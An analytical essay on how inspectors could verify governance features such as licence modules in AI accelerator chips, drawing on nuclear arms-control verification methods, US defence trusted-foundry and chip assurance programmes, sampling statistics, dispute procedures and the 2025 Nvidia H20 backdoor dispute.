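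Managed access is probably good enough for a national regulator, which can prosecute an expert who leaks a design. But a rival state's expert can go home and report what they learned, and the manufacturer would have no remedy.

### A laboratory that reports only pass or fail

A neutral laboratory could examine the whole chip and tell the inspector only whether it passed. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) discuss the equivalent for warheads, inspection with a trusted third party. Finding a third party that both sides trust would be difficult. A laboratory that held the designs of all the leading AI chips would also be an obvious target for spies.

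Nuclear researchers have tried to replace the third party with a machine called an information barrier, which takes a sensitive measurement, such as the radiation from a warhead, and shows only a pass or a fail. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) explains that both sides have to trust the machine. Certification assures the warhead's owner that the machine leaks nothing, while authentication assures the inspector that the result is genuine and that no hidden switch can change it.

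The two needs conflict. To authenticate the machine, an inspector would want to take it away and examine it after the measurement, but by then it may contain secrets. If the owner keeps the machine, the inspector can't rule out that somebody has rigged it. Kütt and Glaser reviewed prototypes going back to the late 1980s and concluded that after thirty years of work, nobody had demonstrated a system that satisfied both sides.

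One prototype for inspecting nuclear warheads used an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has only 4,237 transistors, and hobbyists have mapped all of them. Anyone building the processor at that time is also unlikely to have planned to cheat in a future warhead inspection. The prototype could detect subtle differences between radiation sources in two to three minutes.

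Kowitt and colleagues removed the processor altogether. Their barrier has about 500 simple parts, such as resistors and single transistors, that are large enough to check with X-rays. Only 15 of them carry the full detector signal. In a test at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, the barrier distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium. But the researchers acknowledge that somebody could still substitute a bad part, and they left the detector, cables and power supply for later work.

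Neither machine could compare images of a chip. The Apple IIe takes about 50 microseconds to record one reading, so at one byte per reading, loading a one-terabyte image of a single layer would take about 19 months. The laboratory would need modern processors, and the two sides would face the same problem of verifying those.

Cankaya quotes "one review" as saying that there is "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". The link beside the quotation appears to lead to *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016), which proposes a way to verify warheads without relying on electronics or software. If so, the remark is ten years old and comes from a paper on warheads, not a survey of chip inspection. It still seems current, since Kowitt and colleagues also write that current techniques can't confirm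 the absence of undeclared logic among millions of transistors. Both statements are about ruling out hidden additions, not about confirming that a known licence module is present.

Cankaya proposes that each side bring its own computer into a closed room, so that they don't need a single machine that both trust. Both computers would receive the same data, and a result could leave the room only if their outputs matched. Each side would watch the other's output through a split optical fibre, which has no logic to tamper with. One side could still program its computer to leak one bit with each deliberate mismatch, so the two sides would limit the number of mismatches.

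Cankaya designed this system to check what data centres are computing. If a laboratory used it for die images, both sides would also have to trust the microscope. Each side could bring its own microscope and image the same layer before anyone polished it away. A feature with a million cells might still produce 330 false alarms. A person would probably have to look at those, so the laboratory would also need some managed access.

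### Opening only a few tiles of the layout

The manufacturer could also keep its layout secret and reveal only small parts that the inspector picks. Cankaya and colleagues propose the same principle for data-centre traffic, where equipment hashes everything and an auditor later asks to see particular pieces. For a chip, it could work like this:

1. The manufacturer divides the layout into 10,000 square tiles. On an 858 mm² die, each would be about 0.3 mm wide.
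2. It adds random padding to each tile's data, as in the joint draw of serial numbers, and deposits the 10,000 hashes. The padding also gives identical tiles different hashes.
3. Once the sampled chip is in joint custody, the two sides draw 100 tile numbers at random.
4. The manufacturer reveals the layout and padding for those tiles, and the inspector checks them against the hashes.
5. The laboratory polishes small windows over the 100 tiles, images them and compares them with the revealed layout. Both sides then watch the rest of the die being destroyed.

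Suppose the silicon differs from the deposited layout in 200 of the 10,000 tiles. The chance that all 100 opened tiles are unaltered is

9,800/10,000 × 9,799/9,999 × … × 9,701/9,901 ≈ 0.13,

so the inspector has about an 87% chance of finding at least one altered tile, if the images reveal every alteration.

The scheme works much less well when the alteration is small:

| Altered tiles | Chance of detection with 100 tiles open | Share of the layout to open for an 87% chance |
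|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 87% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% |
| 200 | 87% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 0.01% (one tile) |

An OR gate and a 64-bit register would fit easily into one tile. The chance of finding an alteration that small equals the share of the layout that the manufacturer reveals, so the scheme gives no advantage over showing the inspector that share. Opening different tiles on each sampled chip would improve the odds if every chip had the same alteration, but at 100 new tiles per chip, the inspector would have seen half the layout after 50 chips.

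The inspector should therefore always open the tiles that contain the governance feature and its connections, and choose at random only among the rest. A feature spread over the whole die would suit this scheme better than a compact one. If the designer put one of Petrie's 10,000 security blocks in each tile, someone bypassing them all by altering each block would have to alter every tile, and opening any tile would reveal the change. This works only if the blocks don't share a signal that someone could tamper with in one place.

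The 100 open tiles expose 1% of the designer's layout but far more than 1% of the foundry's secrets. On a chip with 80 billion transistors, each tile contains about eight million transistors. A cell library has perhaps a few thousand types of cell, so the first few tiles would show most of the common ones. If a licensed block occupied 20 tiles, there would be an 18% chance that at least one of them was opened. The manufacturer could limit the damage by opening the tiles only in the closed room.

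Imaging is also slow. The 100 tiles cover 8.6 mm², which would take about 50 days per layer at 2 nm per pixel.

### Proving something about a hidden design

Matching tiles can't reveal a bypass in the deposited layout itself, so somebody still has to review the design. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle let an inspector check the design without seeing it, because such a proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

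Marleau and colleagues give an example with square roots. Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that it knows the factors of 77 without revealing them. (Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, which nobody can factor by brute force.) Every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 77. Finding square roots in this arithmetic is easy only for someone who knows the factors.

1. The inspector picks 10 and sends its square, 100, which leaves a remainder of 23.
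2. The manufacturer secretly picks 6. It sends the square of 6, which is 36, and 36 × 23, which leaves 58.
3. The inspector asks for the square root of either 36 or 58.
4. The manufacturer answers 6 or 60. The inspector can check both, because 60² is 3,600, which leaves 58.

A manufacturer that didn't know the factors could prepare for one of the two questions but not both, so each round would have a 50% chance of exposing it. Its chance of passing 20 rounds would be about one in a million. The inspector learns nothing about the factors, because the manufacturer picks a new secret number each time.

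Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a physical version of this for warheads. Neutrons pass through the object, and detectors behind it count how many arrive at each point. That would normally produce an image of the warhead's interior, so the owner first loads the detectors with the negative of the expected image. If a genuine warhead lets 3,000 neutrons reach a certain point, the owner preloads 7,000 counts there, for a total of 10,000. A fake that let 4,000 through would show 11,000. A genuine warhead shows 10,000 at every point, give or take about 100, so the inspector learns nothing about its shape.

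The owner could try to cheat by preparing a special negative for a fake. To prevent this, the inspector decides at the last moment which set of detectors goes with which object. An owner with one fake and one real warhead would have only a 50% chance that each was paired with the negative made for it.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a test of the idea using detectors that contain no electronics. The test showed that the method could confirm two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) describes a demonstration of a related method that physically encrypts the measurement. In the version that Kowitt and colleagues use, the beam also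 passes through a uranium foil whose thickness the inspector doesn't know. The inspector can compare two objects measured through the same foil but can't work out what either contains.

Marleau and colleagues liked the inspector's last-minute choice but had three objections to the rest. The method shows only that the objects are alike, so they could all be empty containers unless one is known to be a real warhead. A failed test also leaks information, because any error leaves part of the negative visible. If the neutron source didn't fire, the inspector would see the entire negative. Each measurement could also take tens of minutes to hours, so nobody could repeat it as often as cryptographers repeat their challenges.

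The first objection matters less for chips because the required module can be public, so an inspector can look for it without a trusted example of the whole chip. For warheads, *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) notes that even the list of properties to check may be secret. The second objection would be more serious for chips because an image and its negative would have to line up to within a few nanometres.

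A mathematical proof about the netlist avoids the alignment problem. The manufacturer would deposit a hash of the netlist, then prove that it knows a netlist with this hash and that a certain statement about that netlist is true. The simplest statement is that the netlist contains the published licence module, which the manufacturer could show by revealing the relevant part of the file, since the module is already public. Zero-knowledge proofs would be more useful for showing that the cores can't run without the module, because that depends on circuitry the manufacturer wants to hide.

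That statement is also much harder to prove. Marleau and colleagues wrote in 2015 that zero-knowledge methods could in principle confirm any computation, but that proving knowledge of a message with a given hash could take hours or days. One step of the SHA-256 hash, a common test case, has about 135,000 gates. Software has since improved, and a proof of that size can now take about a second. If four transistors make a gate, an H100 has about 20 billion gates, or 150,000 times as many. At the same speed, proving one pass through them would take about 41 hours.

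But one pass covers only one set of inputs for one clock cycle, and the rule has to hold for all inputs over weeks of operation. The proof would also have to hide how the gates are connected, which adds work. Nobody seems to have published a zero-knowledge check of a netlist close to the size of a commercial accelerator, so an inspector couldn't count on one today.

Secure computation is a related technique in which both sides supply secret data and learn only the result. It would let the inspector keep its search rules for hardware Trojans secret, so the manufacturer couldn't design around them. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* explores one form, in which a neural network works on encrypted data. It says that an optimal protocol for verifying warheads still doesn't exist.

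According to Bellemare, some developers use secure processors instead because these methods are slow. The manufacturer's files would go into a sealed area of the processor, and only the result would come out. But both sides would have to trust the company that made the processor. Even a perfect proof would cover only the manufacturer's files and would not show that the finished chips match them.

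### Putting the feature on a separate open chip

The designer could avoid much of this problem by moving the governance feature to a small separate chip with a published design. Inspectors could then delayer that chip completely without learning anything secret. If the chip used an older process with a published cell library, the foundry would have little to hide either. Bellemare argues for combining open hardware with imaging because it would let people check a secure chip without trusting its manufacturer.

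The flexHEG proposal takes this approach with its guarantee processor. In one version, which Petrie and Aarne call the interlock design, the guarantee processor sits in the path of the accelerator's data, possibly replacing its network controller. It can then check or block what goes in and out without relying on the accelerator's own reports.

As with a separate security die, a clean result for the open chip doesn't prove that the accelerator depends on it. The accelerator might also send data by another route, for example through pins that the register lists as test or power connections. Checking the wiring on the board would catch the simpler bypasses and reveal very little. Ruling out the others would require looking inside the accelerator, which would again risk exposing the manufacturer's design.

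How much this matters depends on the rule. Training a frontier model requires thousands of accelerators to exchange data constantly, so a chip that controlled all their connections could enforce a limit on training even if the accelerators were untrustworthy. A ban on running a certain small model might fail, because an accelerator working alone on data it already holds would be much harder to control.

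Rival states might not trust the open chip either. Publishing its design would let both sides agree on what it should do, but they would still struggle to prove that nobody had tampered with a particular copy. Philippe and d'Errico (2020), in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, avoid trusted electronics in their sensor partly because someone can alter hardware below the transistor level. Cankaya advises researchers to give low priority to building processors that two rival states could both trust, and suggests that each side rely only on domestically made chips.

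To follow that advice, the two states could each make an open chip and put both on every accelerator. This would work well for a usage meter, because the states could compare the totals. But if the chips enforced an operating licence, the accelerator would run only when both authorised it, so either state could use its own chip to shut down the other's accelerators.

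## What US defence programmes learned about verifying chip contents

For two decades the United States has tried to rely on domestically made chips in its weapons, because the Pentagon feared that somebody might hide something in a chip meant for a missile or a radio. The Pentagon first looked for factories whose staff it could trust, and later for ways to check the chips and the records of how they were made. An inspector of governance features also has to find out what a finished chip contains, but is checking for a circuit that should be there, whereas the Pentagon was mostly worried about unwanted additions.

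### Trusting the factory

The Department of Defense and the National Security Agency (NSA) started the Trusted Foundry Program in 2004. Mak (2015) described its history in *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, testimony to Congress for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending. The programme began as a contract with IBM, the only American company that could make the advanced chips the government needed. In 2006 the Pentagon opened the programme to companies with older technology.

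The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency, accredits the suppliers. It assesses their people and processes, and both the site and its staff need security clearances. A supplier can be accredited for design, fabrication, packaging or testing. By August 2014 there were 64 accredited suppliers, but only 15 besides IBM could fabricate chips, and none of those 15 offered leading-edge technology. The National Academies later counted 72 suppliers, 22 of which could provide a full foundry service.

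The weakness of depending on one company soon became obvious. According to the Potomac Institute, a policy research group, IBM's renewed contract could have run until 2023. But in July 2015 IBM finished transferring its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a foreign-owned company based in the United States. IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over the loss-making business. Mak told Congress that the Pentagon had no near-term alternative, although its own advisers had urged it ten years earlier to plan for losing a supplier.

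GlobalFoundries agreed to continue the trusted service through an American subsidiary, but accreditation fell behind the industry. *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), from a working group of the National Defense Industrial Association, reported that the most advanced accredited process was 32 nm, when commercial foundries were already at 14 and 16 nm. DMEA accredited a 12 nm process in March 2023. By then Nvidia was selling the H100, made with a process from TSMC's 5 nm family, and the Pentagon had no plan to accredit anything more advanced than 12 nm.

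Accreditation was also never meant to show what a chip contains. *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023) reports the conclusions of 27 experts assembled by the Air Force's chief scientist at Congress's direction. They found that the Trusted Foundry process mainly protects secrets and relies on the factory's normal practices to prevent tampering, without checking that they do. The panel thought it reasonable to assume that cleared staff had not subverted production, but impossible to prove. Accreditation of this kind would not establish any of the five claims about a governance feature.

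### Research on checking the chips

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the Trust in Integrated Circuits (TRUST) programme in 2007. Some researchers planted alterations in test circuits and others tried to find them. DARPA judged the searchers on how many alterations they found, how many false alarms they raised and how long they took. The searchers could compare a chip with its original design, as an inspector with a golden design can.

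A few years later DARPA started Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits (IRIS), which is unrelated to the infrared camera method of the same name. Its researchers had to work out what a chip did from an incomplete specification and judge its reliability from a few samples. An inspector who found an unregistered accelerator in a data centre would have the same problem.

IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, tried two other approaches. One, studied in its Trusted Integrated Chips programme, was split fabrication, in which an advanced commercial foundry makes the transistors and a trusted foundry adds the upper wiring. The first foundry never sees the complete circuit, so it can't easily tell what to alter. NDIA's working group concluded in 2017 that split fabrication would not be practical soon. The second foundry would have to align its masks with another company's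 wafers and use compatible materials, so each pair of foundries would in effect be developing a new process. Both would also have to share closely guarded information.

IARPA's later programme on rapid imaging, RAVEN, sought a machine that could image every layer of a square centimetre of a 10 nm chip within 25 days. At that speed, treaty inspectors would need about seven months to image a whole 858 mm² accelerator die on one machine, and about 176 machines to image 300 dies in a year. Published X-ray scans have been far slower. At the speed of Holler and colleagues' 19 nm scan, a square centimetre would take about 540 years.

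In 2015 GAO listed research into verification techniques among the Pentagon's longer-term options for getting trusted chips, and Mak told Congress that all of these options had risks and limitations. NDIA's working group was more positive two years later. It judged that taking sampled chips apart and comparing each layer with the design was ready for use in sensitive programmes. A company that does this work told the group it could reconstruct a 14 nm design from one to five chips.

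The working group suggested examining a sample from each production lot, at a cost of $100,000 to $500,000 per lot. It estimated about $200,000 for a 14 nm die measuring 5 by 5 mm, or $8,000 per square millimetre. If cost grows in proportion to area, a whole accelerator die would cost about $6.9 million to examine. The earlier assumptions about microscope time give a similar figure, $9.5 million, for five layers at 5 nm per pixel. Examining a chip made on a newer process would require smaller pixels and cost considerably more.

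### Evidence from production data

The Pentagon could not keep all its chip-making in accredited factories, and it bought too few chips to change how other factories worked. Its share of the semiconductor market had fallen below 1%, according to NDIA. The Pentagon therefore began developing "quantifiable assurance", which involves checking for signs of tampering in the data that designers and foundries already collect.

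Modern foundries constantly measure their wafers to control quality, and the records could show that a lot sat idle for several hours without explanation, which might have given someone a chance to alter it. They could also show that the foundry treated one customer's lot differently from the others, or made more wafers than the customer ordered. Coleman's panel described the two strategies as trusting humans and trusting data.

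The idea grew out of a programme to build military GPS receivers, which needed a chip that no accredited supplier could make. The Pentagon refused to exempt the programme from the accreditation rule, so the programme proposed its own protections, which officials eventually approved as a pilot. Getting access to the technology took more than two years.

The largest trial was Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes (RAMP). Two defence contractors designed three chips: a processor for use in space, a chip combining digital and analogue circuits, and a digital transceiver. Intel made two of them on a 16 nm process and GlobalFoundries made the third on a 12 nm process. Work began in November 2021, and the foundries finished the wafers in May 2023.

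Both design teams and both foundries delivered the data that the government asked for. They already collected all of it in their normal work, except the country of origin. The review of the design data found inconsistencies and vulnerabilities that nobody had noticed. But the companies compiled their reports by hand and in different formats, and the amount of data made it hard to analyse. Sharing proprietary information was a major obstacle. The analysts had no estimates of how likely or how serious each threat was, so they treated all threats equally.

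These results show that cooperative companies can supply the records, but not how often the records would expose a hidden alteration, because Coleman reports no detection rate. The trial covered only the Pentagon's lowest level of assurance and left out packaging, and its manufacturing data was still being evaluated when the panel reported. Some panel members worked for Intel or for Microsoft, which led RAMP, so the panel was not entirely independent of the project.

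Even so, the panel rejected the name. It wrote that "assurance cannot be measured or quantified", though people can evaluate it using evidence and analysis. An inspector can calculate the chance that a random sample includes an altered chip, but the panel was considering the whole system, including how likely an attack is and whether anyone would recognise it. Instead of a single score, it recommended assurance cases, which set out a claim, the evidence for it and the assumptions that connect the two. For an operating licence, one assumption might be that the tested chips were made with the same masks as the rest.

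The industry was cautious about zero trust, a related idea from network security in which no part of a system is trusted by default. NDIA's *Zero Trust for Hardware Supply Chains* (2021) called it unproven for hardware, with unknown costs and effectiveness. Congress had told the Pentagon to set security standards for its chip purchases by 1 January 2021, as Rink and Lin of the Pentagon's microelectronics staff note, but Coleman's panel found the work still unfinished in 2023.

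### Which stages the panel considered risky

The panel rated the risk of tampering at each stage of a custom chip's life. It thought the Pentagon had concentrated on mask-making and wafer fabrication, which the panel considered the least vulnerable stages. Leading foundries monitor their processes so closely that an outsider would find it extremely difficult to alter a device undetected at those stages.

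That reasoning depends on the foundry being honest, because its own monitoring offers little protection if the foundry is the suspect. The last column of the table below applies the panel's ratings to a state-backed maker.

| Stage | Panel's rating of tampering risk | If the maker is the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Design | High | High; the registered design may contain a bypass |
| Design verification | Medium to high | High, unless the inspector repeats the checks |
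| Mask-making | Medium to low | High; the maker can order unregistered masks |
| Wafer fabrication | Medium to low | High; a few lots can go through those masks |
| Packaging | High | High; the packager can substitute a die |
| Testing finished chips | High | High; whoever runs the tester can edit the results |
| Configuration | High | High; fuses or keys can switch the feature off |

The panel's high ratings for the later stages are useful to any regulator. The panel rated configuration, the loading of keys and settings, the same as design, whereas NIST's white paper on collusion left it out of its Trojan analysis. If the maker is careless or cutting costs, a regulator with a small budget would do better to watch final testing and fuse programming than to station people in the mask shop.

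### Current guidance for custom chips

Current policy combines the two strategies. The Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025) directs the armed services to buy custom chips from accredited suppliers when these are available. Depending on what is available and suitable, they may also use "evidence-based assurance" or another risk-based method approved by the head of the service or agency. Evidence-based assurance means confidence justified by a logical evaluation of data. The evaluation covers test results, security features and design blocks bought from other companies, and the use of an accredited supplier counts as one more piece of evidence.

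Technical guidance comes from the Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC), a network of government laboratories and offices. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) sets out its three levels of assurance. A programme first decides how much harm would follow if the system failed or an enemy took control of it, and how much the system depends on the chip. The level then determines which attacks the programme has to guard against:

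- **Level 1** covers cheap and useful attacks. They need one easily available point of access, existing public technology and no more than about six person-years of expert work.
- **Level 2** adds attacks that need a well-protected point of access, or several easier ones, and up to 50 person-years of work.
- **Level 3** adds attacks that a state would have to make a national priority, with access to several well-protected points.

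Each level includes the protections of the levels below it. The scale counts attacks on several secure sites as expensive because it assumes that the attacker has to get into the supply chain. A state-backed maker is already in the supply chain, and its engineers might take a few weeks to cut the wire from a licence module on two masks. An attack that would be a national project for an outsider could therefore fall within level 1 for the maker. A treaty body that adopted these levels would have to score each attack again for an insider.

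NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* lists the two newest JFAC reports, both dated 25 August 2026. One is a catalogue of threats to custom chips, and the other is *Application Specific Integrated Circuit Level of Assurance 1 Best Practices*. IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development* says the catalogue has 18 categories of threat, including compromised design software and compromised blocks from outside suppliers. The best-practices report is the first of three, one for each level of assurance. JFAC completed a similar set for reprogrammable chips in 2023.

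Rambus, a company that sells security circuitry for chips, says programmes must use accredited suppliers and processes unless they request a waiver. By its account, the level 1 report calls for additional validation if accredited suppliers don't carry out all of a chip's development and manufacture, to find and reduce the risks in the remaining steps. Programmes should also use additional validation whenever they decide that accreditation alone is not enough. The report offers a choice of protections for each threat, so two programmes could satisfy it in different ways.

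The guidance would cover little of what an AI chip inspector needs to check. It is mainly for single-die packages and leaves multi-chip modules and 3D packaging outside its main scope, so even an H100 with its memory stacks would not fit it well. It also excludes firmware and software.

### What carries over to a governance mandate

The cost of inspecting every lot depends heavily on chip size. A 25-wafer lot could yield more than 60,000 of the 5 by 5 mm dies in NDIA's example, probably enough for an entire military programme. Taking one die apart for $200,000 would add about $3 to the cost of each chip. An accelerator lot has only 1,500 dies, so a $6.9 million examination would add $4,600 to the cost of each. Examining one whole die from each of the 667 lots in the illustrative run would cost about $4.6 billion, more than a tenth of the run's assumed value. A governance inspector would therefore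 have to sample fewer lots or examine only part of each die.

The Pentagon's experience also suggests that a legal right to see a design may not be enough. The GPS programme required its contractors to hand over all design information and share it with JFAC. Confidentiality agreements and licensing terms still kept critical blocks out of the files, even though the suppliers wanted the contract. This limited how far the government could rebuild the design and verify it independently. A registration law would need to settle the rights to outside blocks before tape-out, and treat a deposit with missing blocks as incomplete.

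RAMP showed that companies already collect production data, which makes it easier for a regulator to request. The regulator could specify the format from the start and avoid the manual work that slowed the trial. The records might reveal a careless maker's faulty lot before anyone packages it, but if the maker controls the foundry, they would have the same weakness as a mask log that the foundry keeps itself. RAMP did not test measurements from equipment outside the maker's control.

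Purchase records can be an unreliable guide to where chips were made. Naval Technology's *Risky companies fall through the cracks as US speed up defence procurement* describes a GAO analysis of the federal procurement database, which listed the United States as the place of manufacture for nearly all of $1.3 billion of microcircuits. Pentagon officials said that 88% of chip production and 98% of assembly, packaging and testing take place overseas. GAO (2025) found that the Pentagon's efforts to collect supplier information had given it little insight into the vast majority of its more than 200,000 suppliers. An inspector who relied on a declared factory or country of origin could easily take samples from the wrong place.

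A national regulator would have more leverage than the Pentagon. The Pentagon buys less than 1% of the world's chips, so a foundry can turn it down, but a chip designer can't ignore a regulator's condition on selling to a major market. The regulator could make the designer responsible for getting access to the foundry and the packager. A treaty body would have only the powers its members gave it, and a state making chips for its own military would not need permission to sell them.

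Accrediting the inspectors could still be useful. The Trusted Foundry rules were written to keep classified designs secret, and a laboratory that holds several companies' layouts must keep those secret too. Cleared staff, protected rooms and outside audits would give manufacturers some assurance that their designs were safe. A regulator should accredit more than one laboratory, so that it can still have chips examined if one is sold.

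## When a chip fails, and how far rival states can rely on the result

Even an accredited laboratory will sometimes fail a good chip. Suppose it wrongly fails 1% of them, after its analysts have dismissed failures caused by dust and other obvious errors. If it tests 300 chips from an honest run, the chance that all of them pass is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The laboratory would therefore report at least one bad chip about 95% of the time, and three on average. To cut the chance of any false alarm to 5%, it could wrongly fail no more than about one good chip in 5,850.

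Counting the failures doesn't help much. If 1% of the run were bad, a sample of 300 would contain about six failures instead of the three expected from an honest run, but an honest run would also produce six or more about 8% of the time. About half the failed chips from the bad run would be good. Measuring the failed chips again helps much more if the second measurement's errors are independent of the first's. Only one in 100 of the good chips that failed the first time would fail again, so about 99% of the chips that failed twice would be bad, and an honest run would have only a 3% chance of having any chip fail twice.

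False alarms are most dangerous between rivals. Cankaya warns that an agreement will quickly collapse if the inspecting side treats every technical fault as a deliberate violation, and cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes as an example. But if the inspectors accept every excuse, cheating becomes safer. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to study typical false alarms beforehand and agree on steps of increasing disclosure that end with a decision on whether the fault was an error or deliberate. The proposal does not specify these steps.

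### From a failed chip to a finding

For a sampled accelerator, the steps could be:

1. Stop polishing and repeat the measurement. The laboratory cleans the surface and images the suspect spot again, preferably with another microscope. If the chip failed an electrical test, a different test house repeats it.
2. Examine the duplicates from the same wafer that the manufacturer and the neutral party hold. Both sides watch while a laboratory images the same spot in each.
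3. Find the cause, which may be a defect, an unregistered design revision or a deliberate change.
4. Quarantine the lot. Nobody ships the rest of its 1,500 chips, and the inspector traces any that customers already have.
5. Enlarge the sample. One chip from each of the lot's 25 wafers shows how much of the lot is affected. One chip from every other lot printed with the same masks shows whether the problem extends further.
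6. Refer the case to a joint commission if the two sides still disagree.

The follow-up examinations are much quicker than the first because the laboratory knows where to look. Under the earlier assumptions, imaging a window 0.1 mm wide at 2 nm per pixel takes about 1.4 hours per layer. If the suspect masks printed a quarter of the run, imaging one window from each of 167 lots would take about ten days on one microscope, plus polishing time. Once the inspector understands an alteration, they may also be able to write an electrical test that exposes it and run that test on every chip.

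The inspector should quarantine a lot only after the repeat measurement confirms the failure. At $40,000 a chip, a lot is worth $60 million, so three false alarms would hold up $180 million of an honest manufacturer's stock. All the chips printed with one mask set would be worth $10 billion, so the inspector should quarantine that many only if a chip from a second lot shows the same change.

A clean result from the enlarged sample can show that the problem is small, but it shouldn't cancel the original finding.

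| Cause | Where the difference appears | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory error | Only in the first measurement | A normal image after cleaning |
| Random defect | One die | Normal duplicates, and usually a fault in the chip's own test record |
| Unregistered design revision | Every die printed after the masks changed | A dated layout file that matches the silicon and keeps the feature working |
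| Deliberate change | One chip, a few lots or a whole mask set | Chips that run without a licence, and records or testimony showing that someone intended this |

Images can show that a wire is missing but not why. An engineer's hurried fix could disconnect a licence module as thoroughly as sabotage would. A lot whose chips run without a licence shouldn't ship in either case, so it would make sense to base quarantine on what the chips do and penalties on what the manufacturer intended.

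Intent is easier to investigate through interviews and records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites an interviewee with manufacturing experience who said that many people in a company would normally know about a mask change, because it needs several approvals and leaves a paper trail. A legitimate revision should have such a trail. A state could forge one, but more people would then have to tell the same lie in interviews.

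The same paper lists ways to respond to ambiguous evidence, from mild to severe. The inspecting side can ask for clarification, investigate the suspect area more closely, demand more access than the rules normally allow, or call for data centres to shut down while the investigation continues. Partial penalties are another option, so that nobody can build a large violation out of many small ambiguous ones. For clarification, the paper cites arms control studies that recommend a permanent commission of experts.

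The United States and the Soviet Union had a commission like this for their 1972 treaty on missile defences. Even so, after American satellites spotted a radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, the two governments argued about it until the Soviet government admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty. A commission on AI chips would need firm deadlines, because a large training run can be over in a few months.

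### When the laboratory destroys the evidence

Delayering a chip destroys the physical evidence, whereas the radar at Krasnoyarsk was still standing when the dispute over it ended. By the time a laboratory reaches the transistors, the wiring above them exists only in image files. Researchers already generate artificial SEM images from layout files to train their software, so a state could fake an image of an alteration or accuse its rival of faking one.

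*Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes on the forum of the cryptocurrency research group Flashbots, discusses how one party could convince others of an inspection's result. The participants wanted people to be able to trust secure processors without trusting the manufacturer. They rejected having each buyer take apart a few spare chips, because a buyer might be colluding with the manufacturer and would also have to convince other people. A state that inspects its own chips would likewise have to convince rival states, which might suspect it of colluding with the manufacturer.

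The group didn't arrive at a protocol, but it asked whether a laboratory could stop partway through removing a chip's layers and use the rest of the chip as proof. That should be possible if the laboratory checks each layer before removing it, because the suspect wiring would still be on the die when somebody objects, and the other side could examine it with its own microscope. The delay is acceptable because imaging already takes several weeks, and reviewing the false alarms from one layer of the feature would add about a day.

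Proving which chip the remains came from is harder, because a half-polished chip can't sign an attestation, and opening the chip may destroy its key. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an article on chip supply chains, describes keys that come from tiny manufacturing differences and change if somebody cuts through the chip's outer layers. It also warns that blown fuses are a risky place to keep secrets because they are relatively large and easy to attack physically. That weakness could help if the chip's serial number is stored in fuses, because the laboratory could probably read it with a microscope, provided it hadn't already polished the fuses away.

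To save effort, a laboratory might report clean results for chips it never examined. To catch this, the workshop proposed adding some deliberately altered chips to the sample, committing to a secret list of them in advance, and revealing the list afterwards. If ten of the 300 chips were altered and the laboratory skipped half of the sample, it would have about one chance in 1,000 of examining all ten. According to the notes, however, the manufacturer would have to make the altered chips, which might create new ways to cheat.

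The inspector could avoid this risk by altering the layout files instead, as Puschner and colleagues did in their blind test. A laboratory that did its job would report the false differences. The results would also show how often the laboratory misses a real difference, which the inspector needs to know to choose a sample size. The workshop did not decide what should happen if a laboratory misses a planted change. The simplest rule would be to void its other clean reports from the same batch until somebody repeats the work.

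Planted changes can't stop a laboratory from inventing a violation. To prevent this, the notes suggest analysing chips in public, as is done in some vote recounts. A manufacturer would be unlikely to agree to that for a commercial accelerator, but experts from both sides could watch every step instead.

Adding laboratories is of limited help. If each rival supplies one, a neutral country supplies a third, and the majority rules, the neutral laboratory decides whenever the rivals disagree. When the dispute is over a single connection, a better tiebreaker may be an X-ray scan of a tiny piece cut from the sealed duplicate, because each side can repeat the scan.

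### The H20 dispute and the buyer's demand for proof

A foreign buyer may instead want proof that nobody else can control the chip. China asked for this in 2025, about two weeks after the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to resume selling its H20 accelerator there. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company. Fortune (2025) reports the regulator was concerned that H20 chips could be tracked and turned off remotely.

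The summons was partly a reaction to American proposals for governance features. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator said that US lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was already mature. According to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator asked Nvidia to explain and to "submit relevant proof materials". Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) notes that a summons is not usually considered a penalty under Chinese law.

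Nvidia denied the allegation. A spokesperson said its chips have no backdoors giving anyone "a remote way to access or control them", according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

Nvidia had no obvious proof it could have submitted. China could buy H20s, take them apart and image them under microscopes for years, but it would still have no registered layout to compare with the images and no assurance about future firmware.

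China would need the code, the netlist, the layout and the firmware to rule out a hidden control, and a governance inspector needs the same files to rule out a hidden bypass. Two rival states might therefore benefit from a shared register and a joint examination, with one looking for circuits that disable the feature and the other for circuits that give a foreign government undisclosed control. Both would have to examine far more than the feature itself to show that no such circuits exist.

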